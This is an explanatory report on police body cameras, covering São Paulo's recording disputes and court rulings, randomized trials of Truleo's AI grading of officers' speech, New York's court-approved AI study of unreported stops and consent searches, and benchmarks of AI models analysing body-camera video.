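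In May 2024 the force invited bids for 12,000 cameras to replace the always-on ones. The new model would record only when an officer switched it on, the operations center did so remotely, or software detected a trigger such as a gunshot or sudden movement. It would also save the 90 seconds before activation. According to Brasil de Fato, the state argued that continuous recording drained batteries and cost too much to store. Critics answered that officers would leave the cameras off. In a press statement, NEV-USP (2024) and other groups cited studies in which officers on average failed to activate their cameras in 70% of incidents. That is about twice the share of dispatches without footage that auditors found in New York.

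The dispute reached Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, through a lawsuit over Operation Escudo. Public defenders, who are state-paid lawyers for people who can't afford one, wanted cameras to be compulsory in such operations. The court's president at first accepted the state's promises and only monitored whether it kept them. He changed course in December 2024 in the decision *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). He cited rising killings, officers' repeated failure to use cameras in operations, and tests in which the new cameras still lacked the automatic triggers the state had promised. He ordered the state to make cameras compulsory in police operations, restore the number of cameras to at least 10,125, and keep continuous recording until it could prove that the new activation methods worked.

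The two sides settled in May 2025, dropping continuous recording in exchange for more cameras and automatic activation. Under Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Termo de Audiência de Conciliação* (2025), the state would raise the number of cameras to 15,000, all of the new type, which Motorola supplies. The operations center would switch on officers' cameras automatically whenever it dispatched them, and a running camera would activate others within about ten meters. If an officer stopped recording during a dispatched call, the camera would restart within a minute, and the 90-second buffer would fill the gap. Supervisors in each battalion would have to review a minimum number of randomly chosen videos.

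By August 2026 all 15,000 new cameras were in place, and more than 93% of recordings were activated remotely, according to Nogueira (2026), in *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais*. The 93% figure, from a report to the court, answers the main objection to the new cameras by showing that officers rarely decide when a recording starts. But it leaves out encounters that neither the officers nor the operations center recorded. Stops that officers begin on their own are the most likely to go unrecorded, because the center learns of them only if the officers report them.

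Such a gap may have affected the record of a killing by police in the east of the state capital in July 2026. Jornal de Brasília's *Homem é morto por PMs na zona leste de São Paulo* (2026) reports that the officers wore cameras but, by their own account in the police report, activated them only after the shots. If the buffer worked and they activated the cameras within 90 seconds, the recording should still include the shooting. If they waited longer, the main record of the shooting may be the officers' account.

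### Does the recording mode explain the reversal?

The whole rise in police killings in São Paulo, from 256 deaths to 649, happened while the old cameras were in service. The state could not start using the Motorola cameras under its contract until after the settlement of May 2025, so giving up continuous recording cannot have caused the rise. Brasil de Fato reported from the forum's data that killings in 18 battalions with cameras went from 45 in 2022 to 84 in 2023. That is an increase of 87%, compared with about 27% in the rest of the force, if the two sets of figures use the same definition. Five of the ten deadliest battalions in 2024 had cameras, and they accounted for 120 of the 211 killings by those ten.

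The switch to the new cameras had no obvious effect either. Police killed 356 people in the first half of 2026, nine fewer than in the first half of 2025 (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia de SP matou 13 pessoas por semana no 1º semestre*, 2026). Most of that 2025 period came before the settlement. But the state changed several things at once, adding cameras as it changed how they record, and the small net change could hide effects that cancel each other out.

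Supervision and political backing fit the timing better. Between 2022 and 2024, several kinds of disciplinary proceedings against officers fell by 12% to 49%, the forum reports, and the force opened fewer military police inquiries than in any of the previous eight years. Cameras deter little if officers expect no penalty, and a governor who dismisses complaints about a deadly operation gives officers reason to expect little or none. In *Polícia de São Paulo mata uma pessoa a cada 12 horas* (Andrade, 2026), public security expert Luís Flávio Sapori says the new government clearly abandoned its predecessor's policy of containing police violence.

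One weakness of this explanation is that the change of government affected every unit at the same time, so there is no comparison group like the one in the earlier study. The cameras also weren't always running. A police commander near Santos told the state's police ombudsman that he did not have enough for all his officers, and the Supreme Court found that officers had failed to use them in operations where the rules required it. These lapses are themselves failures of supervision, but they also mean that recording in 2024 was less complete than in the program's first year. A better test would compare how much footage supervisors reviewed, and how often they punished anyone, before and after 2023.

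The state government reported 5% fewer deaths caused by officers on duty in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, and credited other measures, namely training, updated procedures and less-lethal weapons (Secretaria da Segurança Pública de São Paulo, 2025). Killings remain far above their 2022 level. Andrade reports a count by the newspaper Folha that includes both police forces and off-duty officers. It averages one death every 12 hours and 13 minutes from January 2023 to August 2026, compared with one every 20 hours and 48 minutes in 2022.

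### Who controls the footage

Axon made the first cameras used in São Paulo, but the Military Police keeps the footage and decides who sees it, without clear rules for sharing. It has repeatedly refused to give public defenders access, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025). The police can therefore withhold recordings that might incriminate them from the lawyers who need them.

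Officers could also get rid of footage. In the UOL series, the military police officer Bruno Rodrigues Dias described four ways to do it:

- delete the video with a "remove" button;
- keep the camera out of its docking station for 90 days, after which it erases the recording itself;
- change the recording's date so that the storage period appears to have expired;
- for senior officers, claim that the system had scheduled the deletion when the officer classified the video.

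This is one officer's account, and it does not show how common these methods were. They were possible partly because no independent body checked the archive. Always-on recording offers little protection against them, because an officer who cannot avoid making a recording can still destroy it later.

Toledo and colleagues studied what happens when courts ask for the footage. They searched criminal cases filed in 2022 at São Paulo's main criminal courthouse, which receives about 66,000 cases a year. They found 75 in which someone had brought up body-camera footage. Judges made 35% of the requests, the defense 33% and prosecutors 7%. In the remaining cases the researchers could not tell who had asked, and some of the judges' requests may have started with one of the parties. Drug trafficking and robbery made up more than two-thirds of the cases.

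Nobody requested footage at a custody hearing, which takes place soon after an arrest. Lawyers and judges wanted it to test the evidence against the defendant, not to investigate police abuse. In 55 of the 75 cases, the files contained no sign that the police had sent any recording. Some judges had to ask repeatedly, and one threatened to report the force to its internal affairs office after a third request. Other judges saw no need for the footage. One wrote that officers wearing cameras would hardly frame an innocent person, treating the presence of a camera as proof of good conduct.

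In one drug trafficking case that Toledo and colleagues examined closely, the footage, or its absence, led to an acquittal. The police could not find the recording from one officer's camera, and there was some suspicion that an officer had deliberately interrupted another recording. The prosecutor concluded that the officers' testimony conflicted with their own footage. In another drug case, the court convicted the defendant even though the defense pointed out that the videos showed only what happened after officers had stopped him, when the cameras were meant to record the whole shift.

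The cases are few and come from a year when many units had no cameras, and Toledo and colleagues could not open every file. Within those limits, judges mostly continued to rely on the officers' word. To improve access, the 2025 settlement commits the state to an agreement that lets prosecutors and public defenders use the image-sharing system, and to measuring what share of requests the police fulfill.

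Some recordings have exposed abuse. In July 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Câmera corporal grava policial militar de SP fazendo roleta-russa com adolescente* (2026) described a case that came to light because officers' own cameras had filmed one of them miming Russian roulette with a revolver at a young person's head. But clear footage does not guarantee a conviction. A month later, RedeTV!'s *Câmeras corporais mostram PMs matando jovem rendido em Paraisópolis* (2026) reported on footage of officers killing a young man who had already surrendered. The court acquitted two officers in that case.

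## AI scoring of police officers' speech in four US agencies

The randomized camera trials did not test the effect of having people or software review the footage. Researchers have since tested this in four US agencies by giving randomly chosen officers feedback from Truleo's software, which grades how officers speak. In Aurora, Colorado, the feedback reduced substandard conduct, and in Richland County, South Carolina, it increased highly professional conduct. In Apache Junction and Casa Grande, two small Arizona departments, grades improved by an amount that chance could explain, but officers in Apache Junction used less force.

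Truleo's own software measured most of these effects, which makes them hard to interpret. Aurora stopped paying for the product before the first results came out, and Seattle canceled its contract in 2023 after the police union objected.

### How the software grades speech

Truleo's software transcribes the audio from officers' cameras every day and reports good and bad encounters to supervisors, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who led the Aurora and Richland trials, explained the grading in a podcast interview with Jeff Asher, *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. The software analyzes what both the officer and the civilian say. It gives the officer a high grade for explaining a lot, a low grade for swearing, threatening or insulting people, and a standard grade for ordinary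 competent talk.

Nishant Joshi, the police chief of Alameda, California, read out one such assessment for NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). It cited a "high degree of professionalism" in a recent traffic stop and the officer's quick explanation of the reason for the stop. Truleo also gives credit for empathy, gratitude and formal address such as "sir" or "ma'am", according to an article by one of its employees in Police Magazine. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) found that Truleo puts a "risk" label on recordings that contain certain words, such as "dead".

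Accurate grades depend on the software correctly identifying who is speaking. Adrian Diaz, then Seattle's police chief, said in an interview that the system could not tell an officer's voice from a suspect's (FOX 13 Seattle, *There's not much I can say, but I can listen*). Aurora planned to address this by giving the software a "voice print" of each officer.

### Aurora and Richland County

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026) report the two larger trials in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*. They registered the design in advance and randomly assigned about 220 officers in Aurora and about 180 in Richland County to see their own grades on a dashboard, hear about them from a supervisor, or get no feedback.

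The software must also have graded the officers who got no feedback, because the comparison needs their grades. The trials therefore tested the effect of feedback and can't show what happens when a department first starts using AI to analyze everyone's speech. If officers in the comparison group knew about the software and watched their language, the trials understated the software's effect.

Officers in Aurora had significantly fewer interactions that the software rated substandard, and officers in Richland County had significantly more that it rated highly professional. Adams and colleagues call the findings "mixed but positive".

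An earlier summary of the research, from 2024, gave larger figures. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reported from it that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers between July and December 2023. That figure covers all 220 officers, but the lottery helps isolate the effect of feedback only when officers who received it are compared with those who did not. For Richland County, Adams told Asher that officers used "up to" about 80% more explanatory language, which suggests the largest of several estimates. The practical size of these changes also depends heavily on the starting rate. If the software had rated 20 in every 1,000 encounters substandard, a 57% fall would leave about 9, a real improvement that affects only about one encounter in 90.

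Feedback given directly to officers did more to increase highly professional speech, while feedback through a supervisor did more to reduce bad language. This roughly fits deterrence, since an officer loses little by ignoring a poor grade that nobody else sees, but a sergeant who sees it can act on it. Explaining a stop well is more like a skill, which people can practice unobserved. The groups were fairly small, though, with perhaps 60 to 75 officers each if the lottery divided them evenly.

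### Did the consent decree make the difference?

During the trial, Aurora's police were under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform. Denver7 reports that the decree dates from November 2021, after Colorado's attorney general found racially biased policing and unlawful use of force. The attorney general's investigation followed several incidents, including the death of Elijah McClain in 2019. The city set aside the decree's first two years for new policies and training, and the trial took place in the second year. An outside monitor publishes regular reports on Aurora's progress, whereas Richland County had no such oversight.

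Adams and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI review depends on an agency's circumstances. One plausible reason is that supervisors under a decree take flags more seriously, because misconduct can delay the department's release from the decree. City attorneys persuaded Aurora's council to buy the software partly by arguing that it would speed up compliance, according to ProPublica's *Police Turn to AI to Review Bodycam Footage* (2024). Officers in Richland County had less to fear from a bad grade, so the feedback may have worked mainly as encouragement.

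Officers in the two departments may also have spoken differently to begin with. A department whose officers often swear at people has more bad language to remove than one whose officers rarely do, which can improve only at the top of the scale. Aurora also had an unusually committed buyer. CBS News Colorado's *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage* reported that the interim chief, Art Acevedo, had worked for Truleo and said he gave up his stake in the company to avoid any suggestion of personal gain. The new training that came with the decree is a weaker explanation, since it should have reached officers whether or not they received feedback, although it may have made them more receptive to the feedback.

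The effects may have differed less than the results suggest. Suppose feedback cut bad language by 30% in one agency and 20% in another, each with a standard error of 12 points. The first result is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 10 points with a standard error of 17, which could easily be due to chance. A claim about consent decrees needs a direct test of the difference, preferably across a dozen or more agencies, some under a decree and some not. With one of each, any other difference between Aurora and Richland County could be the cause.

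### Apache Junction and Casa Grande

The Arizona trial was smaller, with just under 100 officers across the two departments. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* (2026) reports its results. For six months, a randomly chosen group of officers worked with Truleo and the others worked without it. The researchers compared the groups' professionalism grades, use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

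In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism grades, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but the pooled results were sensitive to correction for multiple comparisons.

The correction deals with a simple problem. A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. Six outcomes in two departments make twelve tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

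1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each result must meet a threshold of about 0.4%. A p-value of 0.02 (a 2% chance of so large a difference if the feedback did nothing) would count as significant by itself but not after the correction. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss, and researchers disagree about which tests to count. A finding that is significant only without the correction is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

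The paper also includes a Bayesian analysis, which estimates the probability that the feedback helped instead of classifying the result as significant or not. For someone with no strong expectation either way, a p-value of 0.10 corresponds to roughly a 95% probability that the effect lies in the observed direction. That sounds much more encouraging than the p-value, but it is based on the same data. A skeptic who expects most police technology to do nothing would arrive at a lower probability.

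The fall in use of force in Apache Junction is the most interesting result from the four agencies because it comes from police records rather than Truleo. It probably rests on very few incidents. If Apache Junction had half of the officers, and they reported force as often as Washington's did, each group would have had about ten incidents in six months. The groups would then have to differ by something like 15 incidents to 5 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect, and when it reports one, the true effect is usually smaller. Washington's pilot likewise found a fall in force that disappeared in its full trial.

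The Arizona project also covers the state's Department of Public Safety, a much larger agency, where a trial could give a clearer answer.

### When the product measures its own effect

Feedback teaches officers what the software counts. Their grades may improve partly because they treat the public better and partly because they say things just to score well, like the Arizona officers who knew what to say to earn a congratulatory email.

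How much this matters depends on the behavior. If an officer explains a stop only to raise a grade, the driver is still better informed. Formality is easier to fake, because a courteous "sir" and a contemptuous one look identical in a transcript. Officers can also shift their bad language to encounters they don't record. Comparing the number and length of recordings between the groups would help to rule this out.

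Independent research gives some support to the behavior Truleo rewards. At Washington State University, about 50 student reviewers coded police footage by hand, noting interruptions, explanations and force. ProPublica reports that encounters without violence were more likely to start with officers explaining what was happening, not interrupting people, and mentioning the camera. This doesn't prove that explanations prevent violence, since officers have more time to explain themselves to someone calm.

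Another approach is to check AI grades against human ones. *Artificial intelligence in police research* used AI to review footage that trained observers had already coded, from a randomized trial of de-escalation training. All five of the AI's measures correlated with the human coding. This supports using the software for research, but officers in the trial presumably had no AI grade to aim for, and the measures could become less reliable once officers try to raise their scores.

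Researchers could check this at fairly low cost by having people grade a random sample of recordings from officers with and without feedback, without knowing which group each came from. They could also survey the drivers. If human graders and drivers noticed the improvement too, the concern would mostly disappear. Without such a check, the Aurora and Richland results are better evidence that officers respond to AI grades than of how much the public gains.

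Figures from the departments and Truleo should be considered separately from the trial results. New Jersey's attorney general took over the police in Paterson in March 2023, after officers killed Najee Seabrooks, a community activist in a mental health crisis. The new leadership made Truleo a centerpiece of its reform plan, which promised to review all body-camera footage and detect force, pursuits, frisks and unprofessional language. The plan describes what the software would do, and any results that Truleo publishes about Paterson come from a company with an interest in selling the software. Alameda reported a drop in use of force after adopting the software, according to Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023). Alameda did not randomly assign the software, so the drop could have other causes.

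Published results are also likely to make the product look better than it is, because few departments publish any and those with good results have less reason to keep them confidential. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, told ProPublica that the vast majority of its customers won't release what the software finds, under pressure from unions and management. Alameda, which did release its findings, was the exception.

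### Seattle's cancellation and the unions' objections

Seattle's police began using Truleo in 2021. On January 15, 2023, the department renewed the contract for two years at $400,000, then canceled it 23 days later. *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, by Mike Carter of the Seattle Times, reconstructs the events between the renewal and the cancellation.

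On January 23, an officer driving at 74 miles per hour struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. Daniel Auderer, vice president of the police union, went to check whether the driver was impaired. Afterwards his body camera recorded him on the phone with the union's president, Mike Solan, laughing about the death and saying that Kandula "had limited value". A week later, Axios named Seattle as a Truleo customer, and the technology news site GeekWire followed on February 3. Solan said he then complained to the chief, who ended the contract the same day.

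Solan had a reasonable grievance, whatever his motives. The department had used the software for about two years without telling officers, which he called "spying" in Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023). He argued that the department should have negotiated AI review with the union because it changed working conditions, and the union complained to a labor board. He also said officers shared the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) concerns about the privacy of the people they deal with.

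The timing made others suspicious. Joel Merkel, co-chair of a city commission that oversees the police, questioned why the department would drop a tool it had just renewed and found promising. Open Vallejo pointed out that Auderer had used the word "dead", which the software labels as a risk. But this doesn't show that Auderer or Solan knew the software might flag their call. Auderer said he hadn't known the camera was recording, although Carter describes a clip in which Auderer seems to notice it at the end of the call and switches it off. Diaz denied any connection and said the software would not have affected the case.

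The department gave several other reasons, including the reaction to the news articles, labor concerns, the city council's lack of interest and difficulty telling voices apart. All of them could be true, and most accounts mention union pressure. The recording was discovered only because an employee working on the investigation of Kandula's death went through the audio. The case reached the city's police accountability office that August. If the pilot covered Auderer's camera, the software had two weeks to flag the call before the cancellation, and apparently nobody acted on a flag.

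Open Vallejo reported a similar case in Vallejo, California, which canceled Truleo in 2021. Union officials there campaigned against the software after it allegedly began flagging unprofessional behavior by officers. Unions can also weaken review without removing the software. Philadelphia's police department bars supervisors from disciplining officers based on spot checks of video. The former head of the city's oversight body said the police union pushed for that rule. Under such a rule, AI review could flag many more incidents while the expected penalty stayed close to zero.

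Aurora's reasons are less clear. The city let its one-year, $250,000 contract expire in March 2024, months before the 2024 summary became public, so it can't have been responding to the published findings. Officers there also had little say in whether the department adopted the software. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado told CBS News Colorado that the department should have consulted them and the community first.

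### The public's words and the public's data

The civil-liberties objection to Truleo concerns the civilians officers talk to. In Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*, Robinson said that software able to isolate an officer's voice could isolate anyone's, and that no regulation stops a police department from using it that way. He also objected to analyzing civilians' speech at all, because civilians are not trained to stay calm under stress.

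Truleo responds that its software separates the two voices and focuses on the officer's. Acevedo added that it automatically redacts civilians' identifying information. These safeguards help protect civilians' identities, but the software still grades what civilians say. The Arizona researchers planned to use Truleo's ratings of community members for gratitude, risk and noncompliance, according to Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*. Such ratings could help show whether officers calm people down. They could also be used as evidence that a particular driver was uncooperative, and the driver may never learn of the rating.

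Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, evaluated Truleo from a civil-liberties perspective, with funding from Arnold Ventures. They recommend that:

- independent researchers test the claimed benefits;
- elected bodies authorize the software before police use it;
- the public can see how the software works and has a continuing say in its design and use.

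Their more radical proposal is to treat footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, so researchers and oversight bodies can use it too. They think tools like Truleo could restore the original purpose of body cameras, which police increasingly use for investigations, but doubt this will happen while the police alone control the data.

The trials partly fulfil the first recommendation. Seattle's experience supports the second, since its police department paid for Truleo from a discretionary fund after the city council refused to fund it. The third faces the resistance Tassone described. Truleo can reassure critics about redaction, but only its customers can release the findings, and most refuse. Wider access would also reduce privacy, because footage shows people at their worst moments, in their homes, often as victims. Any scheme for civic data would need strict limits on who can see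 identifiable recordings.

In a November 2024 article on the website The Conversation, Henne, Gretton and Samuels-Wortley reported that Truleo said police in Australia were using its technology. When The Conversation asked the country's police forces, all but Queensland's said they were neither using nor considering it. Queensland's force said it was running an AI trial with "a variety of technology" for its work on domestic and family violence, and would evaluate the trial before deciding what to do next. It did not confirm that the trial included Truleo. Henne and colleagues warn that software trained overseas may mishandle Australian accents and insults, and doubt that Truleo's measure of "professionalism" reflects the core duties of police.

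In the United States, some new funding is going to software that detects events rather than grading officers' professionalism. According to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), the Justice Department recently awarded the sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, almost $1 million for AI that flags arrests, pursuits and uses of force and lets a supervisor search the footage by typing a phrase. A flagged arrest is easier to check than a professionalism grade because anyone who watches the clip can see whether the arrest happened.

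## How accurately AI reads body-camera footage: the New York study and two benchmarks

With a federal court's approval, university researchers trained AI on New York police recordings to find stops that officers had failed to report. The models, which worked only from transcripts, agreed with legal experts in roughly 72% to 91% of test cases, depending on the task; guessing would have scored 50%. Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI that also analyzes the video images. In one, even the best model missed basic facts, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone, in about one case in four.

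### A stop or a lesser encounter

In 2013 the court ruled, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, that the city's police had been stopping people without lawful grounds and profiling them by race. It appointed an independent monitor to oversee reforms, and in 2021 it approved two studies of body-camera footage. For the first, *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (ISLG, 2025), retired state judges reviewed about 2,000 encounters. ISLG is a research institute at the City University of New York. The second is the AI study, *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026). The current monitor, Denerstein (2026), filed it with the court on April 29.

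New York law sorts police encounters into four levels, and each requires more suspicion than the last. At Level 1 an officer may ask for information. At Level 2 the officer may ask accusatory questions, but the person is still free to walk away. At Level 3, a stop, the officer may detain someone on reasonable suspicion that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. Level 4 is an arrest or a summons.

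Officers must file a report on every stop, so an officer who labels a stop as Level 2 avoids the report and most of the scrutiny that follows. The judges found unreported stops in about 3% of the encounters that officers labeled as low-level. Even when officers recorded a stop, they filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped. More than half of the unreported stops did not end in an arrest, so no other paperwork would have revealed them.

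Voigt and colleagues used 1,702 encounters from the judges' study and 1,156 encounters that officers had labeled Level 2 and the monitor's team had already reviewed. Axon's software transcribed the audio, and the models learned which words and short phrases went with the experts' decisions. The table gives the best result on each task. The researchers split every test set evenly between the two kinds of case.

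| What the model had to tell apart | Who supplied the right answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Properly documented stops and lesser encounters | Officers, confirmed by the judges | 91.0% |
| Unreported stops and true lesser encounters | The monitor's team | 72.9% |
| All stops and all lesser encounters | Both groups of experts | 81.8% |
| Unconstitutional and lawful stops | The judges | 71.6% |

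The software scores highest on the least useful task, finding stops that officers have already reported. Officers who document a stop properly also tend to announce it, with phrases such as "the reason" and "free to go". Unreported stops are harder to recognize, though phrases such as "you can check" and "nothing on me" help identify them. In an article for Vital City, a New York policy journal, the researchers say their tools review footage "with a high level of accuracy", but for unreported stops the tools are wrong in more than a quarter of cases. That error rate is based on only about 430 recordings, so chance could move it by about four percentage points either way.

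Two small language models that the researchers adapted to the task did no better than simple word counts. Voigt and colleagues think newer models may outperform word counts if trained on more labeled encounters.

### From accuracy to an audit

An overseer with limited time needs to know which recordings to watch first, and a model can rank recordings more easily than it can judge each one correctly. Voigt and colleagues simulated this with the 1,156 recordings that the monitor's team had already audited, of which 216 (18.7%) were unreported stops. Among the 300 recordings that the model rated most likely to be stops, 109 (36.3%) were unreported stops. By starting with those 300, the team would have found half of the unreported stops after watching about a quarter of the recordings.

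The other half were among the remaining 856 recordings, at a rate of about one in eight. The researchers suspect that many of these show the detention only visually, for example when several officers surround someone. They therefore advise the monitor to keep sampling some recordings at random, which is also the most direct way to measure how common unreported stops are.

One projection in the New York study is too optimistic. It estimates that the top 3% of the roughly 183,000 low-level recordings made each month, or 5,490, would almost all be unreported stops. The 3% comes from the seven highest-rated recordings in the simulation, all of which were unreported stops. But seven is 3% of the 216 unreported stops and only 0.6% of all 1,156 recordings. Applying 0.6% to the monthly total gives about 1,100 recordings. Even that is generous, because seven out of seven is compatible with a true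 hit rate of about two in three.

### Race and consent searches

In lesser encounters, the models estimated the probability of a stop to be 5 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic people than for everyone else. The gap remained after adjustment for gender, borough and the local crime rate. Officers may be detaining Black and Hispanic people without calling it a stop. But the models could also have learned to associate the way some people speak with being stopped, since 57% of the encounters with Black people in the data were stops, compared with 30% of those with White people and others.

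To check this, Voigt and colleagues trained a model only on encounters with Black people and applied it to everyone. The gap was still about 7 points, which makes the second explanation less likely. Transcription errors could still contribute, because speech recognition makes more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others, and the researchers did not report its accuracy by race. The models also used civilians' words as well as officers', so the gap is not purely a measure of officers' behavior.

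The findings on consent searches depend less on a model. Without a warrant or probable cause, an officer can generally search someone beyond a pat-down for weapons only if the person freely agrees. Voigt and colleagues examined 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had recorded that they asked for consent. The word "search" appeared in 46.0% of them and "consent" in 12.7%. The department's guide suggests wording that also asks whether the person understands, and all three elements appeared in 3.2%.

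Officers more often asked to "check" (36.7%) or asked whether the person would "mind" (16.8%). A "no" to "do you mind?" can mean either consent or refusal. One person answered "No, I'm good" and then had to tell the officer, "I just said don't check me". Officers used "mind" about 5 percentage points more often with Black people than with others, and gave about 20% more commands to Black and Hispanic people during these searches.

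The transcripts miss some words, which would make explicit requests look rarer than they are. On recordings that people had also transcribed, the software correctly transcribed "consent" in four of six encounters and "search" in 80 of 93. After allowing generously for missed words, the researchers estimate that no one said "consent" in at least 75% of the searches.

In 2.7% of the stops, someone said something like "I don't consent", and in 51% of those cases officers recorded that consent was given. That is only about two dozen stops, and some of the people may have refused one search and agreed to another. Still, this is the study's most direct evidence that official records contradicted the footage.

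### When an outside overseer directs the AI

Police departments choose what Truleo's software flags, but in New York the court's monitor and the retired judges set the standard, so the models were used to detect legal violations rather than poor manners. Phrases about explaining things and offering a business card were among the best predictors of an unconstitutional stop, even though they sound like good practice. Software that gives officers credit for explaining themselves could therefore rate an unlawful stop highly.

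An AI's assessments also depend on whose judgments it learns from. In the second quarter of 2025, New York police supervisors found 2% of stops, 4% of frisks and 4% of searches unlawful, while the monitor's team found 9%, 21% and 23% unlawful. A model trained on the supervisors' decisions would have learned to approve nearly everything. The monitor, who had no reason to hide the results, also put them on the public court record, whereas most of Truleo's customers refuse to release theirs.

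The researchers worked under outside direction but did not control the footage. They could not agree with the police department on data security, so professional transcribers had to correct the transcripts inside Axon's system. The transcribers struggled with the interface, and many gave up. The researchers had hoped to correct most or all of the transcripts but ended up with 341. The model that separated stops from lesser encounters was right 87.6% of the time on corrected transcripts and 81.2% of the time on uncorrected ones. All the corrected transcripts came from the judges' sample, which was easier to classify, so better transcription probably explains only part of the difference.

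The researchers also cannot discipline anyone. The department's own quality assurance staff identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024. Eight led to a formal penalty from a supervisor and 110 to a negative comment on the officer's record. The police commissioner acknowledged the lack of discipline in a February 2025 memorandum, but it is not yet clear whether discipline has changed.

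Voigt and colleagues would eventually like the department to run the tools itself, which would end the arrangement that made their study unusual. Police staff in Rochester, New York, have already helped researchers build a footage-analysis tool for police use. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets officers ask questions about footage in ordinary language and rechecks each passage before citing it. The researchers offer the code only to verified law-enforcement and public-safety agencies, so a defense lawyer could not use it to check the answers police get.

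### EgoPolice: recognizing what officers do

The New York models used only words, while *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested models that analyze video. Its 185 hours of public body-camera footage came from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students labeled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. The models classified the clips and answered multiple-choice questions about them.

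According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the 12 models' accuracy on one-minute clips ranged from 11% to 77%. Most video models learn from clear, well-lit, often staged footage, but a body camera swings around on an officer's chest, frequently in the dark. Accuracy on common actions can also hide failures on rare ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, struggled to recognize a drawn weapon, one of the events an overseer would most want to find.

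The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. The researchers also did not test the specialized products that police departments buy. The 77% is therefore a fair measure of general-purpose models from 2025 but weak evidence about the best systems available now. Chung told the university that even 95% would be too low for police work.

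### UKBWV-27: events, evidence and speakers

Mustafa and Husain set a harder task with UKBWV-27, a set of 27 recordings from 16 British police forces totaling 118 minutes. Each system had to list and time the events in a recording and attribute the speech, rather than answer a question about a short clip. The researchers' experimental tool is designed to do this, and the table compares it with three models released in 2026.

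| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances without the right speaker | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 13.7% |

Event F1 combines the share of real events that the system found with the share of its listed events that were real. A system with 63% on both would score 63. An event counts as found only if its type matches and its times overlap by at least 30%. If the system puts a handcuffing at 10 to 30 seconds and the human annotators put it at 20 to 40, the two intervals share 10 of the 30 seconds they cover together. That is a 33% overlap, so the event's timing counts as a match.

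The unsupported rate is the share of listed events that the recording does not back up. It is much lower than the F1 score might suggest, because a system can describe a real event but get its type or timing wrong. Another AI model judged whether each event was supported. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events, but it accepted one of the 25 that they had rejected. Because the sample included so few rejected events, the model's true rate of accepting unsupported events could be as high as one in five.

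The ranking at the top is uncertain. Mustafa and Husain ran each system only once and used the same recordings to help design their prompts. A 2.5-point lead over Gemini on 27 videos could easily disappear on another set. Most of the recordings came from news outlets, so they show more violence than a normal shift, and the models may have encountered news coverage of the incidents during training. Scores fell on long recordings and most of all in shouting or crowd noise, where the best system's F1 was 49.7. Google has replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro since the test, so newer general models may already do better than any system in the table.

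### Who said it

The 27.7% includes utterances the system missed and utterances it attributed to the wrong person. Either error can matter more than a wrong word, and both can carry over into a police report that AI drafts from the audio.

In New York, Axon's software got 31 words wrong in every 100, against fewer than six for the best system in the British test, which used short, published clips. Axon's speaker error rate, which adds up the mistakes as a share of the time people spend talking, averaged 0.706. Speech credited to the wrong person accounted for 0.254 of that, and the rest was speech the software missed or marked where nobody was speaking. Voigt and colleagues call this level of performance "largely unusable".

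As a workaround, they trained a second model to recognize officers from their words. When it labeled a passage as an officer's, it was right 91% of the time, but it found only 61% of officers' speech. For most of the consent analysis, they did not try to identify speakers and counted a word no matter who said it. This inflated their estimates of how often officers explicitly asked for consent, which favored the police. In a hand check of 50 encounters containing "consent", a civilian said the word first in 12, usually to refuse.

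### TrustStat: software that grades fairness

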